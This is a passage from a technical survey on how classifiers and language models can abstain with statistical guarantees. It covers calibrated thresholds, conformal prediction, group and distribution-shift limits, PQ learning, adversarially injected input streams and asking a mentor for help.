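The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried. If each of ten bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50%. Computing each bound with $\delta = 0.5\%$ lowers that maximum to 5%. The correction loosens the bounds modestly. For no errors in 1,000 answers, the bound rises from 0.30% to 0.53% with ten thresholds and to 0.76% with a hundred. For the hospital's 8 errors in 800, ten thresholds raise it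 from 1.8% to 2.3%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to keep the number of thresholds small. The user chooses a risk limit $r^*$ and a value of $\delta$, and the procedure runs as follows.

1. Rank the $m$ calibration examples by confidence score.
2. Put the threshold at the score of the middle example, and count the errors among the examples that reach it.
3. Compute the upper limit on selective risk, using $\delta / \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ in place of $\delta$.
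4. If the limit is below $r^*$, lower the threshold so that the system answers more. Otherwise raise it. Either way, move to the middle of the remaining range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ rounds, then report the last threshold and its limit.

Each round halves the range, so 25,000 examples need only 15 rounds. Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated on about 25,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on a similar number, with $\delta = 0.1\%$ and the largest softmax output as the score. The table shows their results for ResNet-50. Under the "top five" rule, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the five that the network ranks as most likely.

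| What counts as right | Risk limit | Coverage on test images | Error rate on answered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest class | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| Likeliest class | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| Likeliest class | 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |
| Top five | 1% | 38.1% | 0.9% |
| Top five | 2% | 59.4% | 1.9% |
| Top five | 5% | 88.5% | 4.6% |

The best-known result limits the top-five error rate to 2%, with 99.9% confidence, at 59% coverage. VGG-16, an older network, reached 54% coverage under the same limit. The observed error rates are close to the limits, so with this many examples the guarantee reduces coverage very little.

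The proof has a gap, though, because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance. In a binary search, each result determines the next threshold, so dividing $\delta$ by the number of rounds may not be quite enough. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses two safer designs. One fixes a list of thresholds beforehand and divides $\delta$ by the length of the list. The other picks a threshold on one set of labelled data and certifies it on another, so it needs no correction.

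*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar et al., 2026) tests a list of thresholds in order, from the strictest to the most permissive, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use all of $\delta$, because the procedure can certify a threshold whose risk is too high only if it passes the first such threshold on the list, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. However, one unlucky failure ends the search. In one of the paper's runs, the strictest threshold failed, so the system abstained on everything, although later thresholds would have passed.

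### How much a system must withhold

When new inputs come from the same source as the training data, every abstention is a false abstention, so the second requirement amounts to a minimum coverage.

Some abstention is unavoidable if the network's error rate $\mu$ is above the limit $\alpha$. At best, the system withholds only errors. If it withholds a share $w$ of all inputs, its selective risk is then $(\mu - w)/(1-w)$, and setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives

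$$w = \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

The hospital's network, with a 10% error rate, must withhold at least 9.1% of scans to reach a selective risk of 1%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies a more general version of this formula to language models that pick out names in text. With a limit of 10%, a model with 72 billion weights and a 24% error rate must abstain at least 15.6% of the time, and one with 3 billion weights and a 42% error rate must abstain at least 35.6% of the time. Real systems withhold more because their scores don't rank errors perfectly.

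Coverage is a proportion, so engineers can put a lower limit on it the same way they put an upper limit on risk. If a system answers 800 of 1,000 calibration scans at a fixed threshold, its true coverage is at least about 78% with 95% confidence. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) combines both limits in one procedure, which reports that the task is infeasible if no setting meets both.

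### Conformal prediction makes a different promise

Conformal prediction also uses a calibration set, but it guarantees something else. Its simplest form for a classifier has three steps.

1. For each calibration example, compute a misfit score, such as one minus the softmax output for the true class.
2. Sort the $n$ scores and take the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ as the cutoff. With 999 examples and $\alpha = 10\%$, this is the 900th smallest.
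3. For a new input, output every label whose misfit score is at or below the cutoff.

In the earlier example, the softmax outputs were 0.69 for chicken, 0.21 for cat and 0.10 for dog, so the misfit scores are 0.31, 0.79 and 0.90. With a cutoff of 0.85, the set is "chicken or cat".

If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the misfit score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a joint ranking with the 999 calibration scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 lowest, in which case the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds for any network, however bad, because a bad network produces larger sets. The examples need only be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and don't have to be independent.

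The 90% guarantee applies to the sets for all inputs, so a rule that answers when the set has one label and abstains otherwise can be wrong in more than 10% of its answers. Suppose 80% of inputs get one label and the other 20% get every label. The full sets always contain the true label, so if 10% of all sets miss it, those are all single-label sets. The error rate among single-label answers is then 10/80, or 12.5%. If only 20% of inputs got a single label, that error rate could be 50% and the guarantee would still hold.

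The two kinds of guarantee also account differently for chance in drawing the calibration set. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes validity on average over possible calibration sets from validity for the set actually drawn. Basic conformal prediction guarantees validity on average. With 999 calibration examples, the true coverage of the label sets typically falls within about a percentage point of 90%, above or below. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure gives a guarantee for the set actually drawn, which can fail for only a small share $\delta$ of calibration sets.

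### Controlling selective risk on average

Conformal risk control extends guarantees that hold on average from missed labels to other losses, but its original form requires a loss that never rises as the threshold goes up. Selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, can rise. If a system gives three answers and only the most confident one is wrong, its error rate is 33%. Raising the threshold to withhold the least confident answer increases the error rate to 50%.

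*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) deals with this problem. The first step is to rewrite the limit on selective risk as a limit on the average loss over all inputs, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention $\alpha$. The average loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective risk is at most $\alpha$. In the hospital example with $\alpha = 1\%$, the 8 errors contribute 8 and the 200 abstentions contribute 2, so the average loss over 1,000 scans is 1%, just within the limit.

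The system then uses the lowest threshold at which the average loss on the calibration set is at most $\alpha$. The result can exceed the target, but only slightly if the choice of threshold is stable. Let $K$ be the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that the threshold moves when engineers remove one example. The expected loss then exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

$$\beta = \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

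A good confidence score keeps $K$ small, because the error rate then crosses the limit once, cleanly, instead of hovering around it. In terms of selective risk, the excess is at most $\beta$ divided by the coverage. (The printed corollary leaves out this division, which matters when a system answers few inputs.)

On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among answers, Angelopoulos estimated the excess at 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above it after correcting for the estimated excess. Learn-then-Test, which has a 90% chance of meeting the target for the particular calibration set used, was much more conservative and answered fewer images.

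The better kind of guarantee depends on who bears the risk of an unlucky calibration set. A company that calibrates hundreds of separate systems can accept that some will miss the target if the average meets it. A hospital with one system and one calibration set has more reason to accept the drawbacks of the stricter guarantee. The correction in Angelopoulos's experiments also uses resampled data to estimate the excess, and no one has yet proved that this estimate is always reliable.

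Engineers can also apply risk control to label sets. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) calibrates one parameter that controls which inputs the model answers and another that controls how many labels it gives.

### Averages and groups

A system can have a low overall error rate and still have a high one for a particular group. If 5% of its answers concern one group and 20% of those are wrong, the overall error rate is only 1% when all the other answers are right. The hospital's 8 errors could all be among the same 40 of its 800 patients. Abstention can widen the gap in error rates between groups, as it did on the datasets with shortcuts.

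*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that suppresses intensive care alarms it judges to be false. With a 5% limit on risk, 2.9% of its decisions were wrong when all the signals were present, and 7.5% were wrong when it had no usable pulse signal. Overall risk met the limit in all three runs, but risk in the group without a usable pulse signal exceeded it in two. The 7.5% comes from only 16 errors in 213 decisions, so the true figure is uncertain, but a 10% limit gave the same pattern.

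The obvious fix is to set a separate threshold for each group and certify it on that group's examples. This can even raise coverage. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) considers the case where scores barely predict errors within a group, but some groups are much easier than others. Separate thresholds then let the system answer everything in the easy groups and nothing in the hard ones. A single threshold has to rise until the average error rate is low enough, which rejects correct answers from the easy groups.

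The difficulty is getting enough data. Certifying a 1% risk with 95% confidence takes at least 299 answered examples with no errors. For a group that makes up 5% of answers, this means about 6,000 answered calibration examples in total. Certifying ten such groups at once, with the Bonferroni correction, raises the minimum to 528 per group and more than 10,000 in total. With only 40 answered examples from a group, the risk can only be certified to be below 7.2%, even if there are no errors. The ICU study concludes that its small group had too few examples to be certified separately. Refusing to suppress any alarm that lacks a pulse signal would have little downside, but the study calls this a policy decision, not a statistical one.

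Without further assumptions, no method can avoid the choice of groups by giving a guarantee for each individual input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. In their example, a doctor gives patients a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the range is right 95% of the time. This is achievable on average over all patients, but the range might still be wrong for every patient under 25. A patient would want the 95% to hold for people exactly like them.

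If age, weight and symptoms are precise numbers, though, no earlier patient was exactly like this one, so we can't rule out from the data that people with this exact combination respond unusually. Earlier work had proved that any method with a guarantee at every input, for every possible distribution, must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input made up of such precise numbers. A selective classifier can similarly meet such a guarantee by never answering.

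Barber and colleagues then relax the requirement to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges wide enough to miss only 0.5% of all patients. Even if all the misses fall in a single group of 10%, the miss rate there is 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method can do better when inputs vary continuously, so everyone must get the much wider 99.5% ranges.

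The crude method works for selective risk too. A selective risk of at most 0.05% overall guarantees at most 1% in any group that makes up 5% or more of the answers. Certifying the overall bound takes about 6,000 answered calibration examples with no errors in any group. Few classifiers could achieve this at a useful coverage.

A method can do better than the crude one when someone lists the groups in advance, or restricts them to a simple kind such as "patients similar to this one". Barber and colleagues' method finds every listed group a patient belongs to and uses the widest range that any of those groups requires. The usefulness of the ranges depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which measures how many ways the groups can divide a set of patients. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of calibration examples in the smallest group, the ranges are close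 to the best this approach allows. If it is more than about twice the number of examples, the result can be no better than the crude method, under a slightly stronger form of the guarantee.

Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each group separately. This gives label sets the right coverage in every group, but the groups can't overlap, as they would if one were patients over 70 and another were patients with diabetes. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents a method that allows overlaps. Coverage is still hardest to guarantee for rare groups. In one bound from *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), the possible shortfall in coverage is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population.

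### What shift does

A certified threshold can fail even if the network's accuracy on each kind of input stays the same. For the system with a 20% error rate in one group and no errors elsewhere, the selective risk rises from 1% to 4% if that group's share of answers grows from 5% to 20%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single threshold broke the risk limit for at least one group in 47% of resampled trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups.

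The way engineers split their data can also break the assumption without any visible change. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of jet engines from repeated sensor readings. When readings from the same engine appeared in both the training and the calibration data, the calibration errors were too small, and coverage of the prediction intervals on new engines fell by up to 6 percentage points, and by up to 12 in the worst group of readings. The same mistake is easy to make when a dataset has several scans per patient.

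This benchmark mainly tested intervals as shift increases. Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, aiming for intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. In the easiest test, new data came from the same source as the training data. Under soft shift, the new data was skewed towards one end of a variable such as air temperature but still overlapped the training data. Under hard shift, it lay mostly outside the training data. For example, the methods had to predict the strength of concrete older than any in training, a power plant's output on hotter days, or the life of engines with a new type of fault.

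The table gives the average coverage of the intervals for five methods.

| Method | Same source | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformal with a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal, answered points only | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% |

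Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always gave an interval covered between 40% and 75% of true values. The Gaussian process did best among them, partly because its intervals were wide, spanning two thirds of the data's range on average.

Weighted conformal prediction was the exception. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. When a new input is unlike all of them, no finite interval contains the required 95% of the weight, so the interval becomes infinite, which amounts to abstaining. Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of points on average. It abstained on every point in three datasets, and in three others its intervals covered 93–97% of the points it answered. On the concrete dataset, it answered only about eight points per run and covered 67% of them, which lowered average coverage to 88%.

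This is good evidence that abstention can keep a system from making unsupported claims when inputs become unfamiliar. But the method often abstained because it had too few similar examples, not because a guarantee was impossible. Under soft shift, where a guarantee is possible in principle, it still abstained on 22% of points on average. When Lawal and colleagues replaced the estimated weights with exact ones on six of the datasets, it abstained slightly more often, so better estimates wouldn't have helped.

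The other, more serious qualification is that weighting works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In the air-quality data, sensor readings in winter looked much like earlier ones, but the same reading could mean a different level of pollution. No check on the inputs alone can detect this. The method answered 32% of the winter points and covered 95% of those it answered, though the theory did not guarantee that coverage.

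Under hard shift, the deep ensemble failed partly because its intervals were too narrow overall, but they still tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. Withholding the predictions with the widest intervals first would have removed many of the worst ones, but the old data gave no way to determine how many to withhold.

Saeed and colleagues found a similar pattern when language models chose from lists of options. They tested three abstention rules with a 10% risk limit in nine changed settings, such as new subjects or extra options, with three training runs each. The table shows how many times each rule exceeded the limit in its 27 tests, and its average coverage.

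| Abstention rule | Model with 0.6 billion weights | Model with 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Answer when the conformal set has one label | 14 of 27, coverage 54% | 9 of 27, coverage 74% |
| Certified threshold on the largest probability | 15 of 27, coverage 43% | 5 of 27, coverage 56% |
| Certified threshold on a learned score | 5 of 27, coverage 38% | 3 of 27, coverage 56% |

On the smaller model, certifying the threshold did not help by itself, and the improvement came from the better, learned score. This score accounts for the number of options and the gap between the top two, so one threshold suits different tasks better. But it still broke the limit in some settings, and Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data don't cover.

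### Assuming a limit on the change

A guarantee can survive a shift if someone can say how large the shift might be. The calculation for selective risk is simple when at most a share $\rho$ of inputs changes, in any way at all. In the worst case, every changed input turns a right answer into a wrong one. With coverage $\phi$ and an original selective risk $r$, the new risk is at most

$$r + \frac{\rho}{\phi}.$$

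If 2% of the hospital's scans change, the risk could rise from 1% to 3.5%, because 20 more of the 800 answers could be wrong.

Long and colleagues study conformal prediction under several such limits. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the misfit scores move on average. A limit on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance allows a small share of scores to change by any amount while the rest move only a little. To account for the scores that change freely, the system takes the cutoff from a higher position in the ranking. It then adds a margin for the small movements in the rest. To keep 90% coverage of label sets when 5% of scores may change freely, the system would use the cutoff for 95%. If 10% may change freely, the system must include every label to guarantee 90% coverage.

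The weakness here is that the limit on the shift must come from knowledge outside the calibration set. A hospital may know that a new scanner will produce 2% of its images, but it rarely knows how far a new disease or a change in referrals will shift the scores. Some guarantees need no limit on the shift but rest on other assumptions.

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the same kind of guarantee when people alter their own inputs, as loan applicants might to look more creditworthy. Its label sets contain the true label with the chosen probability whichever alteration a person makes, provided that the designer specified a set of possible alterations in advance and the person's is among them. In a version for groups, each group has its own threshold, and anyone in several groups gets the highest of theirs. Allowing a wider range of alterations requires larger label sets, so a system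 that answers only with single labels will abstain more often.

When nobody can state a limit, the only option left is to keep checking. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) renews the certificate during use by obtaining the true labels of a random sample of recent inputs. The resulting limit on selective risk stays valid no matter how often the operator checks it, so the operator can stop the system as soon as the limit gets too high. But the labels arrive only after the system has answered, so this can't prevent the first errors after a sudden change.

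## Guarantees when new inputs can be anything

Guarantees based on calibration data require either that new inputs resemble that data or that there is a known limit on how much they can differ from it. Guarantees are possible without either condition if the correct labels follow one fixed rule that belongs to a hypothesis class chosen in advance. The training data eliminate some of the rules in the class, and the system abstains on inputs where the remaining rules disagree about the label.

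### Answering only where every fitting rule agrees

Suppose each input is a sensor reading, and a reading indicates a fault when it lies between two unknown limits. The hypothesis class contains every possible pair of limits. In the training data, readings of 30 and 50 came with a fault, and readings of 10 and 80 did not. All pairs of limits that fit these four examples label readings from 30 to 50 as faults and readings below 10 or above 80 as normal. For any reading between 10 and 30 or between 50 and 80, some of these pairs give the label "fault" and others give "normal".

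The strictest abstention method, which El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed in 2010, answers only when all the rules in its class that fit the training data agree. If the true rule is in the class, the method never makes an error, because the true rule fits the training data and is therefore one of the rules that must agree. This holds wherever the input comes from, so it covers ordinary inputs, shifted ones and ones an attacker has chosen.

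However, the system may almost never answer. Suppose the training data contain no faults. For any new reading, one pair of limits encloses that reading but no training example, while another pair encloses neither. Both pairs fit the data but disagree about the new reading, so the system abstains on every reading it hasn't seen. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, warn that this can happen even when new inputs come from the same source as the training data. When faults depend on several sensors, each with its own pair of limits, the faulty readings form a rectangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Kivinen proved in 1990 that learning rectangles with no errors and few abstentions can take an exponential number of examples.

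"Knows what it knows" learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh proposed in 2008, applies a similar standard to inputs that arrive one at a time. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", and it then sees the correct label. The aim is to limit how often it says "I don't know". Allowing a few errors can prevent many of these abstentions. Suppose exactly one of a million possible inputs is a fault. A learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain 999,999 times before it finds the fault, whereas a learner that is allowed one mistake can answer "normal" until it is wrong.

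### Few errors anywhere, few abstentions on ordinary inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) define PQ learning in *Beyond Perturbations*. Training examples come from a distribution $P$, and new inputs can come from any other distribution $Q$. The system should give wrong answers on only a small share of inputs from $Q$ and rarely abstain on inputs from $P$.

If $Q$ contains only unfamiliar inputs, the system may have to abstain on all of them, so no useful limit on abstentions on $Q$ is possible. The guarantee therefore limits abstentions on $P$, even though the system will be used on $Q$. This still restricts abstention on $Q$, because the abstention rate on $Q$ can exceed the false abstention rate on $P$ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

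The error rate here is a share of all new inputs, including those the system declines to answer, so it can be low even when the selective risk is high. If the system answers 5% of new inputs and gets 1% of all new inputs wrong, one in five of its answers is wrong.

The sensor example shows how to meet both aims. Suppose the training data contain 100,000 readings, all normal, and the system has to label 100,000 new ones. The training readings divide the number line into gaps, and the whole fault range must lie in one gap. The system abstains in every gap that holds more than 1,000 new readings and answers "normal" everywhere else. It can be wrong only in the gap that contains the fault range, so it makes at most 1,000 errors, or 1% of the new readings.

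False abstentions are rare too. At most 99 gaps can each hold more than 1,000 of the new readings. Even if an attacker fills the 99 gaps most likely to contain ordinary readings, those gaps will on average cover only about 0.8% of ordinary readings.

This works only because the system sees the new readings, without labels, before deciding where to abstain. Otherwise it would have to decide in advance whether to answer or abstain in each gap. If it answered "normal" in a gap, that gap might contain both the faults and all the new readings. If it abstained in every gap, it would abstain on almost every ordinary reading.

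### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class with finite VC dimension $d$. It takes $n$ labelled training examples, $n$ unlabelled new inputs and a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits all the training examples.
2. Among the other rules that fit the training examples, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most new inputs that the system would still answer.
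3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, abstain wherever they disagree and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ to answer the remaining inputs.

Step 2 needs only an ordinary training method. Engineers build an artificial dataset with many copies of each training example and one copy of each new input, and they label each new input with the opposite of $h$'s answer. The rule with the fewest errors on this dataset fits the training examples and disagrees with $h$ on as many new inputs as possible.

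The error limit follows from the stopping rule. The true rule fits the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the search stops, every candidate disagrees with $h$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so $h$ is wrong on at most that share.

False abstentions stay rare for two reasons. Each round removes more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The system also never abstains on a training example, because every rule it uses fits them all. A region built from a limited number of simple rules is unlikely to miss every training example and still contain many ordinary inputs. The false abstention rate is therefore at most about $d/(n\varepsilon)$, apart from a logarithmic factor. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means fewer errors but possibly more false abstentions, and the two limits balance when $\varepsilon$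 is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, both rates are at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}} + \frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For the sensor, $d = 2$, and with 100,000 examples this gives 2.7% at 99% confidence. The attacker can know the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and can replace any number of the new inputs with anything, including slightly perturbed versions of the originals.

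### What the guarantee costs

When new inputs come from the training distribution, a classifier's error falls in proportion to $d/n$, so halving the error takes about twice as much data. Under PQ learning, halving the error takes about four times as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are $n = 10{,}000$ training examples, and 100 rare inputs each make up 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs. About 37 of the rare inputs will be missing from the training data. At most one input is a fault, and the new inputs are only these 100, in equal numbers. If the system answers "normal" on the missing ones and one of them is the fault, it gets 1% of the new inputs wrong. If it abstains on them, it falsely abstains on 0.37% of ordinary inputs. Both figures are of order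 $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1% here. On ordinary inputs, the same "normal" answers would be wrong only 0.01% of the time. Seeing more unlabelled inputs wouldn't help, because they don't show which one is the fault.

Imperfect labels make the limit worse. Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of both ordinary and new inputs. No algorithm can then guarantee that errors on new inputs and false abstentions are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. With $\eta = 2\%$, this bound is 5%, however much data there is. If each label is instead flipped at random with a probability below one half, Rejectron still works with enough extra examples.

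Goldwasser and colleagues also tested how much unlabelled inputs help in practice. They trained classifiers on handwritten examples of eight lower-case letters. For one test, they took a misclassified picture of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, which decides where to abstain without seeing the new inputs, had an error rate of 77%, which must refer to the near-copies alone because the other half of the test set was ordinary. An attacker who finds one confident error can repeat it indefinitely, and a system that judges each input separately will accept every copy.

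Their alternative trained a second classifier to tell new inputs from training inputs, and abstained on those that were clearly new. The theorems don't cover this simplified version, but with a suitable threshold, both errors and false abstentions were low. SelectiveNet had an error rate of only 0.8% when the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters, so the extra information mattered mainly against the attacker.

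The need for unlabelled inputs also limits where the method is useful. A website can check a day's uploads together and remove offensive images afterwards, and a hospital might notice a cluster of unusual lung scans in hindsight, but a driverless car can't wait to collect a batch of inputs before it acts.

### Putting a price on abstention

Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root by returning to Chow's idea of a fixed cost for each abstention. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$, their algorithm has an expected cost per new input of at most

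$$c\,\lVert P-Q\rVert + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n},$$

where $\lVert P-Q\rVert$ is the total variation distance. The first term is roughly the cost of abstaining on the inputs that differ from the training data, and the second is the usual cost of learning from $n$ examples. The system pays almost nothing extra for not knowing which inputs are unfamiliar.

The algorithm chooses when to abstain by minimizing the worst-case total penalty for errors and abstentions across all rules that fit the training data. In the sensor example with no known faults, suppose 900 new readings fall into 10 gaps, with 90 in each. Answering "normal" throughout could cause 90 errors. If an abstention counts as a twentieth of an error, abstaining on all 900 counts as 45 errors, so the system abstains. If the readings instead fall into 30 gaps, with 30 in each, answering "normal" causes at most 30 errors, so the system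 answers.

The table compares the two guarantees for the sensor, with as many new inputs as training examples.

| Training examples | Rejectron: limit on errors and on false abstentions | Priced abstention: cost of learning, as a share of the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 0.009% |

The second guarantee is easier to meet because it counts only abstentions on the inputs that arrive. In the example with 100 rare inputs, PQ learning also counts abstentions the system would have made on ordinary inputs. The second guarantee also limits cost only on average, and Kalai and Kanade show that a guarantee for almost every batch would have to include an extra cost of order $c/\sqrt{n}$. Their version is still preferable for someone who can put a price on a handover, because it reflects what the system will cost to run.

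### Hostile inputs in a stream

Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty modeled this in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). In each of $T$ rounds, an attacker either lets through an ordinary input, drawn from a fixed distribution, or injects one of their own. The system answers or abstains, then receives the correct label. It is never told which inputs the attacker injected. Wrong answers always count against it, but abstentions count only on ordinary inputs.

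Knowing the distribution of ordinary inputs helps a lot. Suppose readings above an unknown threshold are faults. The labels seen so far confine the threshold to a range, and a new reading inside that range splits it in two. The system predicts the label that would place the threshold in the part with more ordinary readings. If the prediction is wrong, the threshold is in the other part, so each mistake at least halves the fraction of ordinary readings that fall in the range. After 20 mistakes, that fraction is less than a millionth. If the system then abstains on every reading in the range, it will make fewer than one false abstention on average in a million rounds.

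Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, extend this to any class with VC dimension $d$. They replace the range with a measure of how much the remaining rules $V$ can still disagree:

$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V).$$

Here $\rho_k(V)$ is the chance that the remaining rules can label $k$ random ordinary inputs in every possible way, and $\beta$ is a number the designer chooses. For each new input, the system calculates what $\Theta$ would become under each label. It abstains if both values are above three quarters of the current $\Theta$. Otherwise it gives the label with the larger value, so a mistake cuts $\Theta$ by at least a quarter.

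The measure starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most

$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

The system abstains on an ordinary input with probability at most $2/\beta$, so over $T$ inputs it makes at most $2T/\beta$ false abstentions on average. With $d = 5$ and $\beta = T = 1{,}000{,}000$, it makes at most 240 mistakes, whatever the attacker does, and at most two false abstentions on average.

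Requiring the learner to know the distribution is demanding, though. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026), Edelman and Goel point out that the 2023 model lets the learner calculate any property of the distribution exactly. The number of samples needed to estimate the necessary quantities in the obvious way would grow like $T$ to a power proportional to $d$. Even $T^5$ would be $10^{30}$ samples here.

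Edelman and Goel also prove that without this knowledge the combined number of mistakes and false abstentions must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ for some classes, even with a VC dimension of 1. For a million rounds, their construction uses about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds each. Each block has about 1,000 possible inputs, only one of which is positive, and which one cannot be inferred from earlier blocks. One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the attacker injects all the others. When a new input appears, answering "negative" has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and abstaining has about the same chance of being a false abstention. Over a million rounds, these small chances add up to on the order of 1,000 mistakes and false abstentions.

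Blanchard and colleagues show that the lowest achievable error is of order $\sqrt{dT}$ when the attacker plans all injections in advance. An earlier method, from Yu and Blanchard's *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), guaranteed an error of order $T^{3/4}$. The system can also trade one kind of error for the other, with mistakes of order $T^\alpha$ and false abstentions of order $dT^{1-\alpha}$.

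The new method can't estimate the distribution from past inputs, because an attacker could inject thousands of copies of one input to distort the estimate. It counts sets of past inputs whose labels the other examples don't determine, and extra copies can't hide these sets. Ordinary inputs arrive in random order, so the latest one is unlikely to be among the few that would cause an abstention.

For $d = 5$, the guarantee for an unknown distribution allows about 15,300 mistakes in a million rounds and 155,000 in a hundred million. With a known distribution, the limit rises only from 240 to 320. The proven minimum for an unknown distribution is only about two mistakes at a million rounds, so the proven difference between the two cases is in how fast the number of mistakes grows.

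An attacker who reacts to the system's decisions is harder to handle. For linear classifiers with $p$ features over $T$ rounds, the bounds on mistakes and false abstentions against such an attacker both contain a term of order $p^5(\ln T)^5$. With two features and a million rounds, this term is about 16 million before any constant factor, so the bounds are not useful at that scale.

Most of these results assume that the system learns the right label after every round. Blanchard and colleagues also cover the case where the system sees labels only for inputs it answers. Hospitals usually have the opposite problem. A radiologist labels the inputs the system abstains on, but the system's answers may go unchecked.

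### When a mistake is irreparable

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a system that gets feedback only when it asks a mentor. A single mistake may also be irreparable, as when a robotic vehicle crashes, so a low average error rate isn't enough. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product

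$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T.$$

The system should do almost as well as the mentor on this measure while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The extra risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations, for some constant $L$. They prove that even under this assumption, a system that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

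To see why, suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has one safe action, which the system can't infer from the other sections. Over a million rounds, a system that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, so it has to guess about 900,000 times, and about half of those guesses are wrong. With $L = 1$, a wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but over 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

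A system can succeed if the mentor's behaviour also follows a rule from a simple enough class. Finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that an attacker can influence their distribution but can't concentrate it too heavily on a few inputs. For fully hostile inputs, Plaut and colleagues require finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that even simple thresholds don't meet.

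The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of candidate rules and draws one to propose each action. At random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of rules that would have proposed a different action. It also asks whenever the mentor has never chosen the proposed action when asked about a similar input. The weights limit how often the system makes mistakes, and the similarity check limits the risk from each mistake.

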